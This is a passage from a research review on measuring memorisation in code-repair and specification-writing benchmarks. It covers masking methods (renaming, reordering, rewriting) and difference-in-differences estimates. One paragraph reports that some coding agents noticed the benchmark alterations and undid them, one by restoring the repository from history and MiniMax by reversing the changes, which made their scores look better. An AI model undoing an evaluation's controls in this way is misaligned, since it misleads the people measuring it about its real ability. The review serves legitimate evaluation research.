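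A model's patches can provide more direct evidence. In the thesis, de Koning examined Lang-43, a bug in the `appendQuotedString` function. When the function reaches an escaped quotation mark, it copies the mark but doesn't move past it, so it reads the same mark repeatedly until the program runs out of memory. The developers fixed this by adding one line, `next(pos);`.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 7 of 10 attempts with the original function and in none with the altered one. It misidentified the main cause every time, yet in 6 of the 10 attempts on the original, it corrected the faulty passage without explaining why. De Koning took this as a clear sign of memorisation.

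This is good but not conclusive evidence. The function already contains `next(pos);` before a similar `return` statement further down, so Claude could have copied the pattern. But the altered function contains the same pattern, and Claude did not use it successfully there. However, De Koning chose this bug because the difference was so large, and the altered function differs in structure as well as names.

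Researchers can also test for memorisation by looking for an outcome that would be very unlikely if the model had not memorised the fix, such as a patch identical to the developers' own. *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Kong, Cheng and Xie, 2025) used prompts designed to make models recall their training data. Over 78% of the bugs the models corrected had patches identical to the known fix.

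This is much higher than the 23.04% maximum Ma and colleagues found, but they counted identical fixes as a share of all bugs, including those the models failed to repair. Kong and colleagues' prompts also encouraged recall, so their figure is closer to how much a model can reproduce from memory than to how much it does during ordinary repair. Exact matches are also sometimes likely without memorisation, since many programmers who understood Lang-43 would write `next(pos);` without having seen the fix.

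A second test changes the faulty code so heavily that the old fix should no longer be the answer. If the model still produces that fix, it is probably recalling it. Masking keeps the old fix correct, so the only evidence of recall is that the model fails on bugs it fixed before masking. After a heavy change, the evidence is a specific wrong answer, which fragile reasoning is less likely to produce by chance. However, a model may also return the old fix if the altered code contains enough clues to make it look right.

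## Renamed repositories for coding agents on SWE-bench

The models in De Koning and colleagues' repair study received the faulty function in the prompt, but a coding agent has to find it first. An agent is a language model with software that runs its commands, so it can search a repository, open and edit files, and run tests before submitting a fix. It uses names to guide its search, and can skip much of that search if the model has memorised the project's layout.

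*Schrödinger's Code Repository* tests four models on masked versions of SWE-bench Verified, whose repositories and fixes were probably in the models' training data. Its masking system, SchrodingerRepo, generates a new version of the repository from a random seed each time an agent starts a task, so later models have no fixed masked copy to train on.

The researchers first looked for direct signs of memorisation. They gave each model a task's ID and part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue in rounds, while human experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't contained. Every model supplied such details for more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overstates how many tasks the models remembered, because it includes names of files and functions, which a model can sometimes guess from the issue and general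 knowledge of the project.

### Four levels of change

SchrodingerRepo can alter a task at four levels, separately or together.

| Level | What changes | How much of the task it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewording | The text of the issue | The whole issue |
| 2. Renaming | Names of folders, files, classes, functions and module-level variables | Everything the agent sees |
| 3. Reordering | The order of functions, classes and methods in a file | Files that the reference fix changes |
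| 4. Rewriting | The way the code near the bug is written | Code that the reference fix changes |

For the first level, one language model rewrites the issue and another checks that no requirement has been lost. When reordering code, the tool maps the dependencies between definitions, since a Python class can't come before a class it extends, and picks a random order that satisfies them. For the fourth level, a separate agent rewrites the code without fixing the bug.

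The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests that expose the bug still failed. They limited both levels to the area around the fix to save computing time. This could undermine the memorisation test, because unusual-looking code might draw the agent's attention to the code that needs fixing.

### Renaming word by word

Renaming follows four steps:

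1. The tool collects the names that the project defines, with the same exclusions as for hashing.
2. It splits each name into words. `QuerySet`, the class that Django uses for database results, becomes `Query` and `Set`.
3. It gives each word a plausible substitute, such as `Ledger` for `Query` and `Suite` for `Set`.
4. It joins the substitutes in the style of the original name, which produces `LedgerSuite`. It can then use `Ledger` in every other name that contained `Query`.

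Hashing would turn `Query` and `QuerySet` into two unrelated strings. When they are renamed `Ledger` and `LedgerSuite` instead, the agent can still see that they belong together and can find both with one search.

The new names look natural, but their meaning has often shifted. "Ledger", for example, means a record of transactions and doesn't suggest a database query. Other substitutes stay closer to the originals. The folder `db/models/fields` becomes `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, although the file `base.py` becomes `anchor.py`. The mask therefore falls between hashing, which removes all meaning from the names, and the synonyms in De Koning and colleagues' study, which were meant to keep it. The drop in performance caused by the names' loss of meaning is probably between theirs too.

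The files on disk keep their original names. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, a translator changes the command to search for `QuerySet`, runs it on the real copy of Django and puts the new names into the results before the agent sees them. This avoids breaking code that builds names while it runs. For example, Django creates some method names from the pattern `get_%s_display`. The agent sees the pattern as `render_%s_label`, but Django still uses the original.

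The translator can cause other errors. An agent might write the ordinary word "label" in a new error message, and the translator could change it to "display". To limit this, the translator records the substitutions it has shown the agent and reverses only those. Reviewers also inspected 100 sampled tasks at each level. A stricter check would be to pass every reference fix through the translator and then run the tests.

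Because the files are unchanged, an agent that suspects it's working on Django could bypass the mask by searching for `QuerySet`, unless the translator blocks the original names.

### Scores at each level

The models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model type commands in a terminal. The SWE-bench website uses the same agent to compare language models. Each run could take up to 250 actions, and the masked scores are averages over three versions of each task. The researchers tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only with all four changes together, on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

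| What changed | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Issue wording | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
| Drop with all four, in points | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 14.4 |

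Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, far more than any other single change. For DeepSeek, all four changes together lowered the score no more than renaming alone, but for GPT-5.4-mini, the other three changes added a further drop of 4.8 points.

Rewording the issue lowered scores by 0 to 2 points, so these models don't seem to rely much on an issue's exact wording, at least while the repository keeps its familiar names.

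Gemini's drop was the largest, but the researchers chose its tasks because models seemed to remember them. Running Gemini on the other 200 tasks would have shown whether its drop was smaller where there was less to remember. Comparing the same two groups of tasks for each of the other three models would be a useful test of memorisation, since the mask and the model would stay the same.

The original scores are low for this benchmark. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 65.0% for the older GPT-5 with the same agent, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%. The SchrodingerRepo researchers left every setting at its default, which for some OpenAI models means no separate reasoning stage. Models that reason longer might handle strange names better, so the drops may not apply to the same models at higher settings.

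### The cost in extra searching

Masking also made the agents work longer. An action here is one command, and input tokens are all the text the model reads during a task.

| Model | Actions: original → names → all four | Input tokens: original → names → all four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 20.5 → 33.5 → 33.1 | 178,000 → 468,000 → 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 → 14.9 → 19.8 | 66,000 → 137,000 → 234,000 |
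| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 → 98.1 → 99.8 | 1.05 million → 3.33 million → 3.70 million |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.0 → not tested → 92.4 | 1.14 million → not tested → 2.69 million |

Input tokens rose faster than actions because the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds about the same amount of text, total input grows with the square of the number of steps. With new names, GPT 5.1 took 1.63 times as many actions, which squares to about 2.7. Its measured input tokens rose by a factor of 2.6, so longer conversations account for nearly all of the increase.

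With all four changes, exploration made up 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's additional actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's. Exploration here means moving between folders, searching, reading files and running small pieces of code to see what they do. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched, while DeepSeek more often ran code. These shares would be more informative alongside the same figures for the original runs, because an agent that always spends four-fifths of its actions exploring would show the same pattern whenever it worked for longer.

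One Django task shows how the searching changed. Django gives certain fields an automatic method such as `get_status_display`, and a bug made this method overwrite any user-written method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched the `django/db/models/` folder for the pattern, found the faulty line straight away and added a check for an existing method. This took 37 actions. In the masked repository, the agent listed the Python files, searched the code and tests for anything related to displaying values, and read configuration files even after it had found the right place. It took 217 actions to submit the same patch.

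Both runs produced the fix, so this example is little evidence of whether the model had memorised it. The agent seems to have lost its knowledge of where things are in Django. The masked run also came close to the limit of 250 actions. DeepSeek averaged almost 100 actions with all four changes, so some of its longer runs may have failed because they reached that limit.

The researchers found a similar pattern using 144 questions about three Python projects from SWE-QA, a set of questions about repositories. With all four changes, DeepSeek's score fell only from 72.97 to 72.42 out of 100, but it took 43% more actions. GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more actions, and its score fell from 70.35 to 65.71. An agent can sometimes make up for missing familiarity by searching more, which the score doesn't measure.

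### When memory replaces reading

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, measured this kind of knowledge by asking models to update a program from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. The models received only a description of the task, with no code or tools, so they had to rely on what they knew about Pydantic. In 32 of 36 attempts, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests.

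The researchers then replaced the names in Pydantic's interface. In 66 of 70 attempts across seven model families, the programs passed the same 24 tests. Those tests covered ordinary application code, while the tests that failed depended on the renamed parts of the library. The models had therefore relied on remembered names to pass another 29 tests, which reflects knowledge of a public library rather than of a benchmark's answers.

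Models' lack of knowledge did little harm once the prompt supplied the missing facts. On four invented libraries, no model met any requirement without the code and the list of changes. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. This fits the behaviour of the SchrodingerRepo agents, which could look up what they no longer recognised but needed more steps.

Old names can also interfere after an agent has found the right information. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or 19 parts of an interface and checked which names the model used. The model handled 30% of the renamed parts correctly when there were 5, but 18% when there were 10 or 19. It mixed old and new names for 8% of the parts when 5 were renamed, 35% when 10 were, and 39% when 19 were. In a masked repository, a model could therefore locate the faulty code and still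 write a fix with names memorised from the original.

### The control on new tasks

To check whether masking simply makes tasks harder, SchrodingerRepo applied all four changes to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. Developers reported the issues in these 110 tasks after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the only model in this part of the study.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | Masked | Relative change |
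|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, score | 46.8% | 35.6% | −24% |
| SWE-bench Verified, actions | 11.25 | 19.83 | +76% |
| SWE-bench Verified, input tokens | 65,905 | 234,216 | +255% |
| New tasks, score | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0% |
| New tasks, actions | 15.82 | 17.11 | +8% |
| New tasks, input tokens | 143,626 | 175,232 | +22% |

The researchers conclude that masking removes familiar cues without making the tasks more difficult. The scores are weak support for this, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If masking had the same relative effect as on SWE-bench Verified, it would remove 24% of them:

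expected loss = 19 × (46.8 − 35.6) / 46.8 ≈ 4.5 tasks

Chance can easily hide a loss of that size. Suppose that, if masking had no effect, running each version once would still leave five tasks solved only in the original form and five others solved only in the masked form. The standard error of the difference would be √10, or about 3.2 tasks. A true loss of four or five tasks would then show up as no loss, or even a gain, more than one time in ten. Averaging over several masked versions would make this less likely.

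A drop of the same size in percentage points is easier to rule out, because losing 11.2 points would have removed about 12 of the 19 solved tasks. The control therefore makes it unlikely that the translator often breaks tasks, but it does not rule out a moderate drop caused by changing the names.

The 19 tasks may also be the easiest to navigate, since the model could solve them without any familiarity with the issue. More solved tasks would make the test stronger, and GPT-5.4-mini can solve more than it did here. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports scores of 38.3% or 50.7% for the same model at its highest reasoning setting, depending on the agent. The benchmark is different, but these scores suggest that the default settings limited the model.

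The action counts are better evidence because they include all 110 tasks, whether or not the model succeeds. If the new names made every repository equally hard to search, the number of actions should have risen by a similar proportion in both sets. It rose by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on the old ones, and input tokens show the same contrast.

Familiarity is a good explanation for this gap, but repository size may also contribute. SWE-bench Verified draws on large projects such as Django, where an agent depends more on names to navigate the code. The researchers noticed that, among the new tasks, masking added more work on those from long-established, popular projects. A model is more likely to remember those projects, but they also tend to be bigger. Matching old and new tasks by repository size would help separate the two explanations.

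If familiarity is the explanation, the actions mainly show recall of repositories rather than of fixes. Some of the 11.2 points that GPT-5.4-mini lost may therefore have come from useful knowledge of popular projects, and the experiment can't show how many came from remembered fixes.

### Smaller changes and smaller declines

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, found much smaller effects with a different kind of mask. They used a program called a sampler, which draws altered versions of a repository at random. For each version, it does the following:

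1. It picks 3 of 14 semantics-preserving transformations.
2. For each one, it picks a random share of the source files. It always includes the files that the reference fix changes and never includes test files.
3. It applies the transformation at 70% of the places in each file where it fits.

Most of the transformations alter structure, for example by swapping the two branches of an `if` statement or wrapping code in a condition that is always true. Two add unused methods or strings containing words from the issue, so that a search returns misleading results. Only one changes names, replacing local variables with dictionary synonyms, or with random five-letter names if no synonym fits. It skips functions, parameters, loop variables and many other names to avoid breaking the program.

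Each version has a 3 in 14 (21%) chance of including this transformation, so only about 4 in every 20 versions rename anything.

The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. It combined four models (Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B) with two agents, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. Each combination attempted each original task 20 times and each of its 20 altered versions once. These were new attempts, so selecting the tasks this way doesn't create an artificial fall, as the filter in De Koning and colleagues' study does.

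Mahmud and colleagues show why one attempt per version is the best use of a fixed budget. With *R* attempts in total and *K* attempts at each version, the variance of the estimated success rate is:

variance = (*K*σ² + ν) / *R*

Here σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty, and ν measures how much results vary between attempts at the same version. The variance is lowest when *K* is 1. The same reasoning applies to masks, so a researcher who has enough compute for 20 masked runs of a task should use a different name map for each.

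| Agent and benchmark | Average original score | Average decline |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 points |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 points |
| mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Bench Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode, SWE-Bench Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

Scores fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. Results also depended on the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 with OpenCode.

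Renaming increased the agents' effort more consistently than it lowered their scores. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agents solved, costs rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0 to 22.9%. Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much per step, so counting steps alone would have made the tasks look easier.

Some agents noticed the changes and undid them. In an early version of the sampler, decoys appeared in so many files that agents often restored the repository from its saved history, so the researchers limited each decoy to ten files. MiniMax still found the alterations in the latest commit of one project and reversed them. Such runs measure performance on the original code, which makes the average decline look smaller.

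### Why the declines differ

The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. In SchrodingerRepo, reordering and rewriting code lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, close to the average drops of 1.3 to 3.7 points in Mahmud and colleagues' study. SchrodingerRepo's larger drops came from renaming the whole project, which Mahmud and colleagues didn't try.

File paths are probably an important part of that difference. SchrodingerRepo renames folders and files, while Mahmud and colleagues left them alone, so their agents could still go straight to a familiar location. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. They then made three changes to the repositories:

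- They renamed the faulty file and placed slightly altered copies of it nearby.
- They sent its imports through a chain of four other files.
- They moved its constant values into separate data files.

The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each change lowered scores on its own. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the models' difficulty combining information from several files and make no claim about memorisation. Their changes made the tasks themselves harder, since an agent could repair a copy that the program never uses. The experiment still shows that scores can fall by more than they did under SchrodingerRepo even when most names in the code stay the same.

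An agent can't undo SchrodingerRepo's renaming by reading the project's history, because the translator also changes the names in whatever the agent reads there. But mistakes by the translator would lower the score, a risk that Mahmud and colleagues' agents didn't face.

The two studies also used different models and tasks. Mahmud and colleagues used strong models on tasks that one of those models had already solved, which left few borderline cases. In the SchrodingerRepo study, the strongest model lost the least, 8% of its original score compared with 19 to 25% for the others. No model appears in both studies, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the mask.

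Changing many names doesn't always lower scores. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) used CodeCocoon to replace about 900 identifiers in each of 25 Java tasks with synonyms from GPT-5 mini. Anthropic's Claude Code went from 89.7 to 92.3 out of 100, and OpenAI's Codex from 87.6 to 87.2. Neither change was statistically significant, and the agents' number of actions stayed within 2% of the original. Scores varied more between attempts at the same task than they changed after renaming, with standard deviations of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

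This could mean that agents cope well with new names as long as the meaning survives, in which case much of SchrodingerRepo's drop would come from names that changed meaning. But Drăgoi's score is the share of tests that pass, and many of those tests already passed before the fix, so an agent could fail to repair the bug and still score above 90. The tasks also came from only two projects, both much less famous than Django, so the agents may have had less to remember. Running SchrodingerRepo's translator with close synonyms on the same SWE-bench Verified tasks would show how much the shift in meaning contributes to the drop.

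## Random and model-written names in TLA+ specifications, with known training exposure

The SWE-bench studies had to infer from each task's age whether a model had been trained on it. In *ALIAS*, researchers at Loyola University Chicago trained some of the models themselves, so they knew which tasks those models had been trained on. They masked the same tasks with random names and with names written by a language model, and graded the answers both by name and by behaviour. These comparisons help to separate three causes of a lower score that most masking studies measure together: the model can no longer recall the task, the new names are harder to work with, and the grading depends on names.

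### TLA+ and its model checker

TLA+ is a language for describing the design of a system, such as a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport, who designed the language, models each run of a system as a sequence of states, called a behaviour. A specification gives the states in which the system may start and the steps it may take. Here is a 12-hour clock, adapted from an example on the TLA+ Wiki:

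```
VARIABLE hour
Start == hour \in 1..12
Tick  == hour' = IF hour = 12 THEN 1 ELSE hour + 1
Clock == Start /\ [][Tick]_hour
```

Here `hour'` is the value of `hour` after the next step, and `/\` means "and". The last line lets the clock start at any hour from 1 to 12. Each step then either advances it by one hour or leaves it unchanged.

Two tools check a specification. SANY, the parser, checks that the text is valid TLA+ and that every name has a definition. TLC, the model checker, explores every state the system can reach (12 for the clock) and tests the properties listed in a separate configuration file. An invariant, such as `hour` never exceeding 12, must hold in every state. A temporal property, such as the clock eventually showing 12, covers whole behaviours. The configuration file also sets the size of the system, such as the number of processes.

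This makes transformation errors easier to catch than in ordinary code. A masked Python program can pass its tests and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. TLC checks every reachable state, but only for the sizes set in the configuration file.

TLA+ also suits a study of memorisation because public examples are scarce and models have probably trained on most of them. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a test in which another benchmark's developers asked Claude to specify the etcd database, which uses the Raft protocol. Claude's answer looked like the specification in the Raft paper's appendix and had little to do with etcd.

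### The 111 tasks and two masks

In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) collected 1,300 specifications from 13 public repositories and had language models describe each one in English. In each task, a model receives a description and must write the whole specification. For *ALIAS*, largely the same group started with the 146 tasks that describe a system and have a working configuration file. They kept the 111 whose masked versions passed both SANY and TLC.

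The model never receives the published specification (the reference), so masking changes only the names in the description and the names that TLC checks for in the answer. In the other experiments, models had to read masked code.

The random mask replaced each identifier with a random string of the same length. `TypeOK`, a conventional name for a check on the variables' values, became `Octvcq`, and `BarrierProperty` became `Bvwcdylhaazalut`. The length matters because TLA+ groups conditions by the column where they start, so a longer or shorter name could change a formula's meaning. A fixed seed makes the mask reproducible, as a salt does for hashing.

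Masking the descriptions was harder, because many identifiers are also ordinary words. Simple replacement turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm". The researchers therefore used three rules:

- Always replace a name that the configuration file uses.
- Otherwise, keep lowercase words and the names of TLA+ modules.
- Replace every other identifier.

These rules prevented damage to 45 descriptions but left most of the meaning in place. Before masking, the descriptions contained the words that 219 of the descriptive identifiers were based on, and they still contained them for 199 afterwards. For example, the masked description of a barrier, which makes processes wait for one another, still uses the words "barrier" and "process".

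For the natural mask, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a meaningful replacement for each identifier in 100 of the tasks, and the researchers checked the results with SANY and TLC in the same way. Of the 100, 77 passed. Some of the others may have failed because the new names differed in length from the originals and disturbed the layout.

### The drop when TLC looks for exact names

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each wrote five specifications for every version of every task. The researchers first graded them as *TLA+-Bench* does, by running TLC with the task's configuration file. The table shows the share that passed. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no drop.

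| Model and tasks | Original | Random names | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 111 tasks | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 (5.0 to 15.7) |
| GPT-5, all 111 tasks | 9.2% | 7.0% | 2.2 (−0.4 to 4.7) |
| Opus 4.8, 78 tasks with a hidden name | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 (not given) |
| Opus 4.8, 33 tasks with every name stated | 68.5% | 61.2% | 7.3 (−2.4 to 18.2) |

Opus lost about a third of its score. The lower half of the table suggests a cause other than memorisation, although a typical masking study would take the drop as strong evidence of it. In 78 tasks, the configuration file lists at least one name that doesn't appear in the description. For the barrier task, TLC looks for `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, neither of which is in the description. Masking changes these to `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which a model has no way to infer.

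These 78 tasks account for almost four-fifths of Opus's lost points. After masking, Opus failed all five attempts at each of these tasks that it had passed at least once with the original names.

With the original names, a model can guess or recall some of the names TLC checks for, as with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. Of the 333 hidden names, 77 follow conventions such as `TypeOK`. Success on a task whose requirements can't be guessed can therefore be a sign of recall in itself. OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. Opus's 11.3% on the hidden-name tasks may also partly reflect recalled names, but the scores don't distinguish recall from good guesses.

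Even without masking, models score lower when they aren't told which names they must use. When Bisharat and colleagues gave models the names of the required constants and properties, the older Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26% of tasks, up from 16%.

### Grading by behaviour

The *ALIAS* researchers then graded the same answers without requiring any of the hidden names. Their method relies on refinement: one specification refines another if every behaviour it allows is also a behaviour of the other. The grader works in three steps:

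1. It pairs each variable and constant in the reference with one in the answer, trying identical names first and then up to 60 other arrangements.
2. It checks that the reference allows everything the answer allows, and that the answer satisfies the reference's own properties.
3. It checks that the answer allows everything the reference allows.

An answer passes if both checks succeed with the same pairing. For the clock, an answer that counts to 13 would fail step 2. An answer in which the clock never moves would pass step 2, because the reference allows the hour to stay unchanged, but fail step 3, because the reference also allows it to advance. An answer that calls its variable `h` and its step `Advance` could pass both.

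This grading covers 90 of the 111 tasks. Most of the others involve random values, test files for the TLA+ tools, or constructs that the grader can't translate.

| Model and grading, 90 tasks | Original | Random names | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, by name | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 (4.7 to 16.9) |
| Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 (−0.9 to 7.3) |
| GPT-5, by name | not given | not given | 2.4 (not given) |
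| GPT-5, by behaviour | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 (−3.6 to 3.3) |

Opus recovers about 7 of its 10.4 lost points when the scoring ignores names. In the barrier task, all five of its masked answers failed when scored by name but passed when scored by behaviour. GPT-5's drop disappears entirely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the interval includes drops of up to 3.3 points, which would be almost a third of GPT-5's score.

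The grader makes some mistakes. It can reject a correct answer, for example when the reference uses 0 and 1 and the answer uses FALSE and TRUE, because it can't match them. It rejected all 105 specifications that the researchers had deliberately broken, but these were easy cases, because the researchers kept only alterations that TLC had already shown to change the number of reachable states.

Grading by name also passes weak answers. TLC checks each property as the answer defines it, so an answer that defines `TypeOK` as always true satisfies that check. Bisharat and colleagues found that, of 30 passing answers from three leading models, nine never left their starting state and another nine checked only the types of the variables.

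To allow for errors in the behaviour grader, *ALIAS* recalculated the drops, counting an answer as correct if it passed either grading. Opus's drop was then 5.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 10.2, and GPT-5's was 0.4. Name-dependent grading therefore seems to explain between half and 70% of the drop first measured for Opus. The rest could come from lost recall, from the new names making the task harder, or from both.

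### Whether Opus lost more on files it could recite

If Opus did worse because it could no longer recall the specifications, its largest drops should be on the ones it had memorised best. To test this, the researchers gave Opus up to the first 40% of each published file, along with its repository and path, and asked it to continue the file. They measured the longest run of tokens that matched the real file.

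Opus produced a matching run of at least 50 tokens for 46 of the 111 specifications. It also did so for 25 of the masked copies, which existed nowhere online, because TLA+ files contain a lot of standard text. With grading by name, scores under masking fell by 8.7 points on the 46 tasks with long matches and by 11.1 points on the other 65. Scores did not fall on the 11 tasks that showed the strongest signs of recall after allowing for standard text.

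Another possibility is that Opus could still recall published specifications after masking, because the descriptions still named well-known algorithms such as Paxos. Graded by behaviour, Opus lost 1.2 points on the 32 tasks that named an algorithm and 4.1 on the other 58, a difference that chance could easily produce. The tasks that named an algorithm were also much harder for Opus, which scored 13.8% on them and 52.1% on the rest. The comparison is therefore too rough to rule out recall through these names, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

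### Random names and natural names on the same tasks

In the paper's main results, Opus scored 20.0% with natural names and 18.2% with random ones when scored by name, and 37.7% and 35.3% when scored by behaviour. These percentages come from different sets of tasks, because the natural mask was valid for fewer, so the gap may not mean that natural names lower Opus's score less. The next table uses only tasks for which both masks were valid.

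| Model and grading | Tasks | Random names | Natural names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, by name | 77 | 19.7% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 61 | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5, by name | 77 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5, by behaviour | 61 | 10.8% | 11.1% |

On matching tasks, the advantage of natural names almost disappears under grading by name and reverses under grading by behaviour. Graded by name, Opus scored 0.3 points higher with natural names (95% interval −1.6 to +2.3). The researchers treated differences within 5 points as equivalent, and the whole interval falls within that range.

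The match has little to do with what the names mean, however. If TLC looks for a name that isn't in the description, a correct answer fails whether that name is `Octvcq` or a sensible one like `ValuesInRange`. Both masks replace the same hidden names, so both cause the same failures.

Grading by behaviour removes that problem. Opus scored 1.3 points lower with natural names under this grading, but the interval runs from 6.2 points lower to 3.6 points higher, so either mask could be somewhat harder.

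Opus also wrote the natural names on which it was tested. It probably produced names that are easy for it to work with, which should have raised its score under the natural mask, but no advantage appeared. GPT-5, which did not write the names, did about equally well under both masks, but it solved too few tasks for its result to add much evidence.

Random names did more harm in several of the experiments where models read code, perhaps because those models had to keep track of the names. In *ALIAS*, the model reads an English description with a few odd names, then chooses most of the names in its answer. The close match between the two masks probably doesn't extend to tasks such as repairing code or searching a repository.

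### Training two copies on different halves

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows which of these specifications Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 saw in training. Measuring recall directly would mean comparing a model trained on a task with an otherwise identical model that wasn't. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) did this for ordinary text by training many models on random subsets of a collection and comparing, for each example, the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

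The *ALIAS* researchers used a cheaper version with only two copies of each model:

1. They split the 111 tasks at random into halves of 55 and 56.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, on the first half and another copy on the second. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples.
3. They added the same 292 other TLA+ tasks to both training sets, so that both copies learned the language equally well.
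4. They tested both copies on both halves, with the original names and with random ones.
5. They repeated the experiment with a larger open model, Gemma 4 31B.

Each copy trained three times on every description and reference specification in its half, always with the original names, so every task had one copy that had trained on it and one that hadn't. This allows exposure to be compared on the same tasks, whereas De Koning and colleagues compared old Java bugs with new ones that also differed in difficulty and variety.

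### Separating lost recall from name cost

The researchers compared the masking drops with a method called difference in differences. If *c*ₛ is a copy's pass rate on original task *s*, and *r*ₛ its pass rate on the masked version, then:

difference in differences = (1/*n*) × Σ [(*c*ₛ − *r*ₛ)ˢᵉᵉⁿ − (*c*ₛ − *r*ₛ)ᵘⁿˢᵉᵉⁿ]

Unseen tasks serve as held-out tasks, so the drop in performance on them estimates the effect of changing the names. Any further drop on seen tasks estimates the effect of lost recall.

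Graded by behaviour, the Qwen copies lost 4.9 points on unseen tasks and about 8.2 on seen ones, so:

difference in differences = 8.2 − 4.9 = 3.3 points

| Drop in points, graded by behaviour (95% interval) | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Unseen tasks (name cost) | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| Difference (lost recall) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

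The new names themselves, rather than lost recall, accounted for about 60% of Qwen's drop on tasks it had trained on, and about a quarter of Gemma's. Attributing Qwen's whole 8.2-point drop to memorisation would therefore overstate the lost recall by a factor of about 2.5. The estimates of lost recall are similar for the two models, but both intervals include zero.

Replacing the original names with random ones removed less than half of the advantage Qwen gained from training on a task. Training raised its pass rate on that task by 7.6 points (3.8 to 12.0) with the original names and by 4.2 points (1.1 to 7.8) with random names. The masked score was therefore not a clean measure of what Qwen could do on new tasks.

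However, some knowledge of a program's structure is legitimate. *DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on the logic language Datalog, describes it as ordinary competence to know the shape of a standard construction, such as the one for finding everything reachable from a starting point.

Under grading by name, the estimates of lost recall were 3.5 points for Qwen (0.4 to 6.9) and 5.8 for Gemma (1.5 to 10.5). A copy trained on a specification has also seen its hidden names, and masking makes that knowledge useless. The lost recall is real, but some of it is recall of the names TLC checks for, which matters only because the grading is by name.

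### How far to trust the 4.9 points

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used difference in differences to track memorisation during training. It compared the change in a model's predictions on text it had just trained on with the change on text it had never trained on. The method assumes that predictions on both groups of text would have changed equally without that training. *ALIAS* makes a corresponding assumption that, apart from any effect on memory, new names lower scores by the same number of points on seen and unseen tasks.

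That may not be quite right, because the same relative loss takes more points from a higher score. On unseen tasks, Gemma's score fell from 14.0% to 12.7%, a relative loss of about 9%. The same relative loss from its 22.0% on seen tasks would be 2.0 points instead of 1.3. The higher starting score could therefore account for about 0.7 of the 3.6 points attributed to lost recall.

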